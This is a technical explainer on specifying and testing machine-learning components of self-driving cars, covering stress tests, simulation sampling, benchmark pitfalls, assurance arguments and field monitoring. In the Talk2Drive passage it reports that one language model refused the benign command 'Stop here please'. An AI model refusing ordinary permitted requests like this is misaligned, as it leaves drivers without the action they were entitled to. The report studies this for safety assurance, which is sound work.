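The usual assumptions still apply within each group. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) lists independent inputs, test data that represent real use, and enough samples to support the claim. If all the images in a "rain" group show drizzle, weighting can't make up for the missing heavier rain.

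### Stress tests

Testers use a stress test to find failures rather than to estimate how often they occur. Sahu and Carlan propose choosing a measure of data quality, adding test images where the measure shows a gap, and checking whether performance falls. If it does, the new images were worth adding. The testers then repeat the process with other measures.

Their second case is a network that marks the pixels of railway track. The testers had labelled the images by contents and conditions, and the test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7% coverage). But there was no label for fog, and when Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog, the mean IoU, here calculated from pixels, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Random noise reduced it to about 5%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test set is adequate if the list of conditions is incomplete.

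Stress tests can also be too artificial. For the stop-sign recogniser, Sahu and Carlan generated images that produced combinations of internal signals missing from the original test. The recogniser missed 98.33% of these signs. This result is relevant to safety only if a camera could record similar images, which the experiment doesn't establish. Concentrating on unusual cases also risks neglecting ordinary ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

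Hawkins's verification data contain extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that are hard for human drivers. Recall on that dataset is probably lower than on the road, but nobody can tell by how much without the exposure weights. Testers should report recall separately for each condition.

### Importance sampling in simulation

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in a simulation, then gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for this. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 kilometres on real roads, but once every 10 kilometres in the simulation. Each resulting crash counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. If 20 crashes occur in 10,000 simulated kilometres, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one crash in 500,000 kilometres. Observing 20 such crashes without the method would take about 10 million kilometres.

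*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) measures the gain from importance sampling in a simple cruise-control model where one car must brake behind another. With ordinary sampling, uncertainty fell roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so 100 times as many runs made the estimate about 10 times as precise. With importance sampling, uncertainty fell almost in proportion to the number of runs. The model treats cars as points and contains no camera or neural network, so finding the dangerous cases was much easier than it would be for a perception component.

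Liu and colleagues apply the method to complete traffic, using a simulation built from recorded driving in which other vehicles make dangerous manoeuvres more often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The system was also competent in only 6 of 14 basic driving skills. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the test took about 3,500 simulated episodes and 936 hours of running time.

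This is a crash every 332 miles, which ordinary simulation would also have found quickly. The result doesn't show that the method can confirm a crash rate as low as a human driver's, where it would be most useful. The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the same software and reported 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, "about 2,000 times" the human rate. Its measured rate is only 38% higher than the other study's. The rest of the difference between the two comparisons comes from *TeraSim*'s lower human baseline (1.86 instead of 3.00 crashes per million miles).

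The *TeraSim* result has a more serious limitation for ML components, because the simulation gave the planner the true positions of all objects and the true state of the traffic lights. It did not test perception, so a detector that missed every pedestrian would not have changed the crash rate.

The method assumes that the simulation includes every important kind of failure. If testers never simulate a child running out from behind a van, no correction can add the missing crashes, and the confidence interval will not reflect the gap. The method also assumes that simulated road users behave like real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for often leaving out emergency responses, such as drivers braking when they notice danger. Without these responses, the simulation produces collisions that a real driver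 might have avoided, so both the number and the types of crash may be wrong.

Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate for a completely virtual test. Engineers can check a simulation by recreating some real drives in it and comparing the results. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 60 metres in the simulation but at 45 metres on the track, the simulated crash rate is probably too low. Engineers have to repeat the comparison in rain and at night, since a simulation that is accurate in sunshine may be wrong in other conditions.

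### Formal verification

Formal proofs, such as the haze proofs described earlier, cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that would never turn up in a test. But Sahu and Carlan noted in 2024 that such methods worked only for networks with a few thousand neurons, whereas road detectors have millions of neurons and parameters.

Besides size, another obstacle is that a proof about one image applies only to altered versions of that image. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so testers still have to choose images, and they need a representative sample to support a claim about how the component behaves on the road.

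*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) avoids the size limit by treating the detector as a source of measured errors and verifying the rest of the system. The researchers ran 500 approaches at 6 metres per second in the CARLA driving simulator and collected 181,000 detection results. They grouped the results by distance and estimated a range for the probability of detection in each group. From these ranges, they calculated a range for the probability that an emergency braking system would keep the car safe, and compared it with simulated runs in which the system controlled the brakes. The calculated range contained the true probability of safety for every group size they tried. When they used single estimates of the detection probability instead of ranges, the result never contained it.

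This supports using confidence bounds at component level, because an error in the detection rate carries over into the vehicle-level result. The 181,000 results still come from only 500 approaches. Grouping them into 5-metre distance intervals gives about 4,300 results per group, but the number of independent results in each group may be closer to 500. A model based only on distance also leaves out the persistent misses described earlier, such as those of unusually shaped vehicles.

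### Shadow running and replay

In shadow running, the new software runs in cars driven by humans, where it receives the sensor data but cannot steer or brake. A million cars that each drive one hour a day would accumulate 300 million hours in 300 days. Failures are hard to notice, however, because nobody labels the images. Engineers can look for moments when the driver braked and the software would not have, but this misses cases where both overlooked a pedestrian. If such comparisons reveal only half of all failures, 300 million hours without a recorded failure support a failure rate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour instead of 10⁻⁸.

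After any software update, engineers have to repeat the road test unless they recorded the sensor data and can replay them through the new version, which Betschinske and colleagues say is common in the industry. Replay can replace the new road test if the engineers have validated it and the hardware stays the same. A different camera resolution, a different mounting position or the vibrations of a different vehicle can change how well the detector works. In 2021, a company announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no detailed information about it. Old recordings may also no longer represent current traffic.

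Shadow running and replay are also limited in the same way as recorded drives, because other road users cannot react to what the new software would have done.

### Reused test sets and lucky models

Suppose a model fails the 59-sign test, and its developers retrain it and test it again on the same signs. If the true recall stays just under 95% and each version's errors are independent of the last, there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. If the developers also look at the missed signs and add similar images to the training data, later scores increasingly measure how well the model has learned these 59 signs.

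Choosing between models has a similar effect. Suppose developers train 20 models, all with a true recall of 94%, and test each on 200 signs. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the best score will typically be about 97% by luck alone. In Hawkins's process, developers select a model using internal test data, and others then verify it on separate data. This keeps the lucky score from counting as evidence, as long as nobody returns to the verification data to choose a different model.

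A project can therefore keep a sealed test set and use it once for each release. If the model fails, the developers can add the missed signs to the development data, and the testers collect new ones. New signs are expensive to collect in rare conditions, so the developers should use ordinary test data to check that the model passes by a good margin before anyone opens the sealed set.

### Component tests and vehicle tests

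A component that passes its tests on a workstation can still fail in the car, where the computer may use less precise arithmetic or drop frames when it is busy, and the windscreen may blur the edge of the image. Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target hardware and to evaluate their effect on safety. A simple first check is to run the component on the same 1,000 images on both computers and compare every output.

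Vehicle tests cover the whole system from the lens to the brakes, but they are slow and do not show which part caused a failure. If a car in Hsu's tests gave no warning, the detector may have missed the mannequin, or the decision software may have ignored a correct detection. Recording the detector's output during each run would show which of these happened.

Vehicle tests are too few to establish a low miss rate, but they can check predictions from component tests. Suppose the component tests predict that the car will confirm a pedestrian at an average distance of 58 metres, but 30 track runs at 20 metres per second give an average of 49 metres. If the distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 metres, the standard error of the average is about 1 metre, so chance does not explain the 9-metre gap. The car travels that distance in 0.45 seconds, which might be a processing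 delay that the component tests left out. The engineers then have to find the cause and correct either the software or the time budget for braking.

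## When one network drives from sensors to steering

When a test car brakes too late for a pedestrian, engineers can check when its detector first reported the pedestrian. They can do this because one part of the software passes a list of detected objects to the next, at a point called an interface. Engineers also use this list to measure recall, position error and false detections. Newer driving software weakens or removes the interface by training one network, or several joined together, to turn camera images into a planned path.

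### Three designs and who uses them

The term "end-to-end" once meant a network that converts a camera image directly into a steering command. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, it now includes networks that identify objects and produce maps internally, if developers train the parts together for the final driving plan.

UniAD, a research network from 2023, is a modular design with parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. The parts exchange lists of numbers that people cannot read, but they can also output readable objects. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed interfaces let engineers assure one part and update it without assuring the whole system again. Training the parts jointly removes much of this advantage, because improving the planner can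 change the detector.

Other networks output only a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds, which a controller converts into steering and braking. Developers may train these networks with object labels, even though the networks don't output a list of objects in the vehicle.

Vision-language-action models add a language model. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, the language model generates a short explanation of the situation, and a second network then generates the trajectory (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). NVIDIA introduced this approach in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Abbaspour and colleagues describe Alpamayo as a set of open-source "teacher" models for developing other driving systems. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents another vision-language model that plans trajectories.

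Waymo's robotaxis combine features of all three designs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained end to end controls them. But Waymo rejects using a single network from pixels to steering in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Vision-language models provide hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals, but Waymo considers them too slow for real-time control. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of secondary notes, adds that the main model keeps a readable representation of objects and road elements for the validation layer to use.

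Ullrich and colleagues name Tesla and Wayve as companies adopting jointly trained modular designs. This is the researchers' classification, not the companies' own description.

### What happens to each kind of requirement

| Requirement | With an object list | With only a trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Component detects the stop sign | Car stops at the line |
| Dataset | Scenes cover the ODD and labels are correct | Recorded driving must also be worth copying |
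| Unwanted behaviour | Detection does not depend on crossing stripes | Braking does not depend on crossing stripes |
| Runtime monitor | Checks boxes and scores | Checks the planned path |
| Mitigation | Second channel can compare objects | Second channel needs its own object list |

The earlier stop-sign requirement allowed the detector to fail at one sign in 10,000. A single network has no separate detector, so the same limit applies to the car's failure to stop. Testers still need 29,956 signs without a failure, but a real or simulated car must now approach each one, because a stop planned from one recorded image doesn't show that the car would complete it. If the car drives on, testers also can't tell from the result whether the network missed the sign or planned badly, so developers don't know whether to add images of signs or examples of braking to the training data.

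Dataset requirements remain, but they have to cover behaviour. If a third of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a network that imitates them may learn to do the same, even though every image is sharp and every sign is visible. Good drivers also rarely drift towards the edge of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Guan and colleagues describe another problem with demonstrations from a simulator. The software that produces them may know the true position of every object and brake for a child whom the camera can't yet see. The network then receives examples of braking for no visible reason. A dataset requirement could address all three problems:

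The training data shall contain at least 500 recoveries from positions 0.5 to 1 metre off the intended path. Demonstrations shall rely only on information available to the vehicle at the time. Reviewers shall exclude drives that break traffic rules without a safety reason.

The figure of 500 is again a placeholder. Abbaspour and colleagues also report a demand for annotations that link a driving decision to its cause, for example, that the car slowed down because a ball rolled onto the road.

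When one network drives from sensors to steering, output checks apply to the planned trajectory instead of to bounding boxes. Following a curve with a radius of 30 metres at 15 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 15² / 30 = 7.5 m/s², more than most tyres can manage on a wet road. A monitor can reject this path without any information about the scene. It can also compare successive paths, since sudden changes between them destabilise the steering, as *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out. The monitor can check much less if the network outputs only a steering angle.

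A smooth, drivable path may still lead through a pedestrian, and a monitor can detect this only if it has the pedestrian's position. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving challenge. In preliminary experiments, the driving network lost most of its points through at-fault collisions, mainly because it failed to brake for slow or stationary vehicles ahead. The developers added a separate object detector that triggers emergency braking. This safeguard again depends on a list of detected objects, so the requirements for recall, position error and operating point still apply. Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, so it needs its own performance and dataset requirements.

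### Explanations that may not control the car

A network can still output detected objects or written explanations for a monitor to read, but these help only if the driving decision depends on them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this dependence by training driving models with different kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, but removing data on the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

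Comparing separately trained models can't establish whether one particular model uses its own explanation, an objection raised in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). Its method changes the meaning of the generated text, or removes a relevant object from the camera image, and checks whether the trajectory changes accordingly. The image test also works for networks without language, and can replace part of a detection requirement:

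> Testers shall select scenes in which a pedestrian is the only reason to brake. In at least 99% of image pairs, the planned path shall include braking for the original image but not after testers remove the pedestrian.

A car that brakes because of the crossing stripes would fail this test. The text test is harder to turn into a requirement. If testers change the car's explanation from "pedestrian ahead" to "road clear" and the car still brakes, its driving is safe in that scene, but the explanation is useless for monitoring.

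### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network plans a path from recorded images, and testers compare that path with the one the human driver took. The plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so a small steering error changes the next camera image.

The usual open-loop measure, the distance from the human driver's path, can give a dangerous plan a better score than a safe one. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to its left and half pass 1.5 metres to its right. A path straight through the obstacle has a mean squared error of 1.5² = 2.25 m². A path on either side has an error of 0 m² half the time and 3² = 9 m² the other half, which averages 4.5 m², twice the error of the path that hits the obstacle.

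The earlier finding of no clear link between this measure and driving scores comes from seven models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. UniAD stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst driving score in simulation. VAD and Hydra-NeXt had almost identical errors (0.91 and 0.92 metres) but driving scores of 39 and 66. Recalculating the rank correlation from the seven results gives −0.14 instead of the published −0.36, but this does not change the conclusion.

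The NAVSIM score's closer match with driving scores comes mostly from its measure of progress. Across eight models, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. One reason is that all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so they differed little on that measure. The driving score is also a poor measure of safety. Under one of the two scoring protocols, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.50, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties (0.49) therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

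Closed-loop tests can also give misleading results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 simulated routes. Its default controller can override the network's steering and steer towards the next point on the route instead, and in some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. The study repeated the test on a standard subset of ten routes with this override turned off, then also with route points spaced as in training. For comparison, it tested a car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at 5 metres per second.

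| Driving score | UniAD | VAD | Car that ignores its sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default controller | 53.4 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| Network's own steering | 19.8 | 52.5 | – |
| Own steering and corrected route points | 26.1 | 59.3 | – |

Under the default settings, both networks scored less than 5 points above a car that could not see, which is about as much as repeated runs of the same model differ, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. UniAD's later drop of 34 points is much too large for such variation to explain, although ten routes are too few to estimate either network's ability precisely. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mainly measured how long a car stood still (correlation 0.97).

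*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a compromise that combines two four-second stages. Its scores correlated strongly with those from eight-second closed-loop simulations, particularly for learned planners. The second stage starts from altered positions to test recovery, but the network doesn't revise its plan as it drives. The method therefore can't detect errors that build up over several minutes.

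In closed-loop tests of vision-language-action models, the rate of close encounters depends on whether the test counts all of them or only those that were the car's fault. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports an at-fault rate of 11% for both its own model and Alpamayo-1.5, but counting all close encounters raises the rates to 41% and 37%. A requirement therefore has to specify which encounters count. Additional training by trial and error halved the rate at which the Qwen model left the road, from 24% to 12%, but its progress fell from 54% to 48%.

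*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as supporting indicators. They are most useful for comparing versions of one design. A Waymo study cited in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families.

### Language models that take driving commands

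A carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model cannot choose its training data or trace how the supplier built it, so the dataset requirements described earlier can't be applied in the usual way. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover constructed a safety argument for such a model, covering one hazard, delayed steering, with two possible causes. The model may respond too slowly, which falls under ISO 21448, or it may not do what people intend, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers under "value alignment". They found the available solutions under both documents "currently incomplete".

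ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment. Its suggestions include adversarial testing, specifying values and training with a model of what people prefer. The carmaker can test the model and give it written instructions, but retraining it requires resources and access that usually only the supplier has. Feakins and colleagues also found no clear account of how a safety monitor for such a model would work.

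Talk2Drive is open-source software in which a driver speaks a command, a language model interprets it and a script controls the car. In a test of the software, four models each received 30 commands. The distances in the last column assume a speed of 20 metres per second.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance during longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 92 m |
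| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 91 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 105 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Not given for the whole system | 105 s | 2.1 km |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". The models' outputs matched those of a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure correctness, because the rule interprets "Please speed up" as a lane change to the left.

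The experiment shows that dangerous delays and refusals can occur, but 30 commands are too few to estimate how often. It also used spoken commands and general-purpose models, so the measured delays don't apply to a driving model such as Alpamayo, which has its own hardware and timing. Newer models may respond faster, but that would not solve the carmaker's lack of control over training.

### Should safety depend on inspectable parts?

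The best argument for inspectable parts is that they make rare failures easier to study. One hour of recordings can test a detector on thousands of objects, and engineers can combine its failure rate with those of other parts, provided they also measure failures with shared causes. Testing by driving alone takes much longer. At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's 200 million miles amount to 10 million hours. Even with no failures or software changes, the lowest limit those hours could support is 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 30 times the 10⁻⁸ used earlier.

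Components with readable outputs also help investigators after a crash. Investigators of the Tempe collision could trace how the software kept reclassifying the woman and discarding her earlier positions. A record of planned trajectories alone would have shown that the software planned to drive on, but not why. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot try again. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he was criticising competitors' systems.

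One argument for whole-system evidence is that a requirement at an interface is only an estimate of what the planner needs. Detection scores may be only weakly related to planning, and an object list discards information from the images, as Guan and colleagues note. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observed that UniAD handles perception and prediction well, but its planner makes little use of the results. UniAD could therefore have passed component tests despite driving poorly. Ullrich and colleagues add that assuring modules separately has limits when perception, prediction and planning all influence one another. On this view, engineers should measure how the whole car drives and add an independent check that can stop dangerous plans, whether or not anyone can explain the network's decisions.

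That check has to be independent in practice. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator and an automatic critic all built on the same foundation model. A weakness in this model could cause a driving error and also keep the simulator or critic from revealing the error. Waymo describes the validation layer in its cars as separate, but its 2026 article gives no figures for how many dangerous plans the layer catches.

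Existing benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because the models they compare also differ in size, sensors and training data. A fairer experiment would be to train two otherwise identical networks on the same data and force one to plan only from a readable object list. If one crashed in 2% of simulated scenes and the other in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 scenes per network for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer crashes without the list would show that requiring it makes driving less safe.

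A company could also record component scores and closed-loop results for 20 successive software releases before each one goes on the road. If the component scores predicted which releases later had more collisions and near misses better than the closed-loop results did, that would support requiring inspectable parts. The decisive measure of an independent check is the share of the driving network's own dangerous plans that it stops, tested on failures that nobody used to develop the check.

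## Arguing that the requirements are met, and keeping the argument valid

A test report might show that a detector found 99% of the stop signs in a test set. Readers also need to know why 99% is enough, whether the test signs resemble those on the road, and whether the car runs the tested model. An assurance argument sets out the reasoning that connects each safety requirement to its evidence, so that someone outside the project can check every step.

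### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model detects stop signs in 95% of frames". The context gives the conditions under which the claim applies. A strategy is the reasoning that links smaller claims to the larger one they support. Evidence, such as a test result, supports the smallest claims.

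*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build this tree while developing the component.

| Stage | What the team does | What the team claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Takes over the allocated requirements and describes the component's surroundings | The component satisfies its allocated requirements |
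| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements for the model | The model requirements are a valid translation |
| 3. Data | Writes data requirements and creates development, internal test and verification sets | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Trains and compares models | The training process and the chosen model are sound |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers, or proves properties of it | The model meets each requirement |
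| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and plans for expected errors | The allocated requirements still hold in the vehicle |

Every stage of AMLAS ends with an argument pattern, which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence. Borg and colleagues, who used AMLAS for their simulated emergency braking system SMIRK, report that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

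AMLAS covers only the ML component. It assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption.

### A short argument for the stop-sign detector

The rewritten stop-sign requirement demands at least 10 detections between 80 and 50 metres from the sign, with at most one failure in 10,000 signs. A short argument for it could look like this:

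| Element | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim 1 | The component confirms stop signs in time, failing at no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Context | Dry urban roads in daylight, up to 30 mph, ten frames per second |
| Assumption | The vehicle-level analysis set the limit of 1 in 10,000 correctly |
| Strategy | Argue about the model first, then about its use in the vehicle |
| Claim 2 | Any model that meets the model requirements keeps the component within the limit in claim 1 |
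| Evidence for claim 2 | Simulations and tests on complete approaches to signs |
| Claim 3 | The model detects signs in 95% of frames and reports phantoms in at most 1% of frames without a sign |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Independent test results for each partial domain, a label audit, and proof that no test sign appears in the training data |
| Claim 4 | The component still meets the limit in the vehicle and throughout its use |
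| Evidence for claim 4 | Comparison of outputs on both computers, track tests, monitor tests and field data |

Claims 2, 3 and 4 together support claim 1. Project documents usually contain plenty of evidence for claim 3. Claim 2 is the step most often missing, and in this example it is false.

If misses were independent between frames, a detector that finds signs in 95% of frames would detect a sign in fewer than 10 of 22 frames about four times in a trillion. The detector from the earlier example also meets claim 3, but it misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame, so it fails at 500 times the permitted rate.

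AMLAS offers two main ways to check claim 2. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe the result. The simulation should use the worst detector that the requirements permit. With the detector that never detects 5% of signs, 59 simulated approaches to different signs have a 95% chance of including at least one missed sign. Simulating a detector that misses at random would not have revealed the problem.

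One way to repair the argument is to add the limit per sign to the model requirements and test it directly, which takes 29,956 different signs without a failure. The other is to change the system, for example by adding a map that contains 99% of all stop signs and having the car stop if either the map or the detector indicates one. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the gaps in the map, the detector may then miss one sign in 100, and 299 signs without a failure are enough. AMLAS allows a looser model requirement where another part of the system provides redundancy, but the team must support the independence with evidence. Temporary signs at roadworks could undermine that independence, because they may be missing from the map and also look unlike the training images.

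Even the AMLAS guidance contains an example without this step. It starts from Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement for detecting pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, and turns it into a rule that no box the model predicts may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box around the whole pedestrian. A model that predicts no boxes, or only boxes that are far too small, would satisfy this rule. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, a box that is 10% too tall also places a pedestrian at 45.5 metres instead of 50, an error nine times the 50 centimetres that Gauerhof and colleagues allowed.

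Under the guidance, the team should also list every allocated requirement that the model requirements do not fully cover. Reaction time is a typical example. It depends on the vehicle's computer as well as the model, so engineers can test it only after installation.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer rarely has time to check every link, but a few complete chains reveal most weaknesses in the method:

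1. Choose one hazard and follow it down to a requirement, a dataset and a test result.
2. Choose one test result and follow it up to a hazard. A result that leads nowhere may have been easier to obtain than the one the project needed.
3. Compare dates and version numbers. The threshold should be older than the result, and the tested model should be the one in the car.
4. Recalculate one threshold from its stated assumptions.
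5. Describe the worst component that would still pass, and ask what the car would do with it.
6. Ask for the list of known weaknesses and the name of the person at vehicle level who received it.

The table gives a question for each kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Question | Good answer | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | How did you get from the hazard to this number? | A calculation that states how long errors are assumed to last and how the team measured this | A threshold without a derivation, or one just below the model's score |
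| Robustness | Where in the ODD is the component weakest? | Results and numbers of independent objects for each partial domain | One score for the whole ODD |
| Dataset | Which safety requirement led to this demand, and what did it exclude? | A dated requirement and a list of rejected or missing data | A requirement written after collection that every image happens to meet |
| Unwanted behaviour | How did you look for cues that nobody suspected? | A described search, including the failures it found | A list of tests that all passed |
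| Runtime monitor | How many of this component's own errors does it catch? | Detection and false alarm rates on difficult recordings that nobody used to build it | Tests only on easy cases or artificially deleted detections |
| Mitigation | What happens if no alarm comes? | A time budget and a measured rate of shared failures | "The driver takes over", without a time |

A late data requirement can be acceptable, because AMLAS permits existing datasets if the team explains why they suit the new purpose. The reviewer should then check whether the requirement would reject any data. The developers in the Hawkins stop-sign example reused a network from an autonomous truck as their starting point, on the grounds that the two driving scenarios were similar enough. The five data requirements do not cover the images used to train the truck's network, which may have come from a higher camera and may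 include signs that the team later used for testing.

### What engineers report from practice

Four interview studies describe how such requirements go wrong in companies.

| Study | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heyn and colleagues (2023) | 10 people, five companies, including telecoms | Training data and monitors |
| Habibullah and colleagues (2023) | 19 people, five companies | Requirements for perception |
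| Saeeda and Abraham (2026) | 16 people, 13 of them from industry | Changing requirements |
| Babu and colleagues (2026) | 10 people, one carmaker | Leakage between training and test data |

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports that six interviewees described missing criteria for the variety or completeness of data. One project had agreed to collect images in "varying weather conditions", and a function developer asked what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Where nobody had answered such questions, teams selected data by habit and documented little of it.

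Five interviewees had trouble choosing metrics and limits for monitors, and did not know which confidence score would indicate a correct output. Four could not look inside the model, in one case because the supplier kept the details secret. Others worried about the computing power a monitor needs and about it rejecting correct detections, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker. One objected that teams had shifted all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, and relating confidence scores to measured performance before using them as alarms.

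The missing link between levels also came up repeatedly in the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), where about 90% of the participants discussed how to break requirements down. One participant could estimate the accuracy a function needs, but could not tell from this how precise the annotations have to be. Annotators disagreed about which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) examines data and annotation problems using the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

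One participant rejected the top-down approach because they considered it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements at the start. They preferred to begin with a rough set and refine it through road tests. Testing is a good way to discover missing requirements, but the argument becomes circular if engineers lower a threshold to the level the model has just reached and then present the same test as evidence that the model meets it. Engineers who revise a requirement need to justify the change by reference to the hazard and test the model on new data.

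Both of these studies predate ISO/PAS 8800. Half of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained that the safety standards in use gave no suitable guidance on machine learning. The new specification fills part of that gap, but documents can still go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham held the interviews for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) between March and June 2025, after the specification was published. They conclude that written requirements gradually stop matching what retrained models do, and that a backlog builds up when software updates arrive faster than teams can validate them. New sensors cause similar trouble if engineers postpone recalibrating the software that combines their data. One engineering manager added that consumer crash tests now differ from country to country, so several versions of the same requirement coexist.

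Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, found that everyone they asked had a similar basic definition of leakage, but machine-learning engineers thought about how to split the data, while designers and verification engineers thought about whether it covered the right scenarios. Teams usually noticed leakage from suspicious results rather than with a dedicated tool, and they relied on experience to prevent it. A verification engineer who checks only scenario coverage could therefore approve a test set that contains signs used in training.

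The four studies cover at most 55 people. Researchers in Gothenburg carried out or took part in all four, mostly with companies active in Sweden. The studies show which problems occur, but not how often, and none of them measured whether a badly specified dataset led to a worse detector.

### Monitoring and retraining after release

An argument can become false without anyone changing the software, for example when towns put up new signs, hedges grow, or drivers take the car to places nobody expected. Skoglund and colleagues therefore require in-service monitoring to check continuously whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold. AMLAS similarly requires a check for each important assumption, such as a light sensor for a detector tested only in daylight. It also requires a log of expected errors and the system's response to each.

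Fleet averages are a poor way to find new triggering conditions. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, spread evenly over 10,000 signs. At the permitted rate, the fleet misses about 10 of the 100,000 approaches. Then a hedge grows over one sign and the cars miss it on half their approaches, which raises the total to about 15 misses a day. Chance alone produces 15 or more on one day in twelve, so nobody would investigate. But five misses at the same sign on the same day practically never happen by chance. Engineers should therefore group field data by place, weather and type of object. Because a car cannot report a sign it did not detect, they also need a reference, such as a map or the actions of human drivers.

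Engineers feed each new triggering condition back into the safety analysis. They estimate how often it occurs, decide whether the cars may still drive in it, and write a data requirement and a test for it. If they then retrain the model, much of the old evidence no longer applies, because it describes the previous model.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may remain valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
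| Retrained model | All model tests, operating point, monitor's detection rate, vehicle tests | Hazard analysis, allocated requirements |
| New camera | Match between data and camera, all model tests, delays | Hazard analysis |
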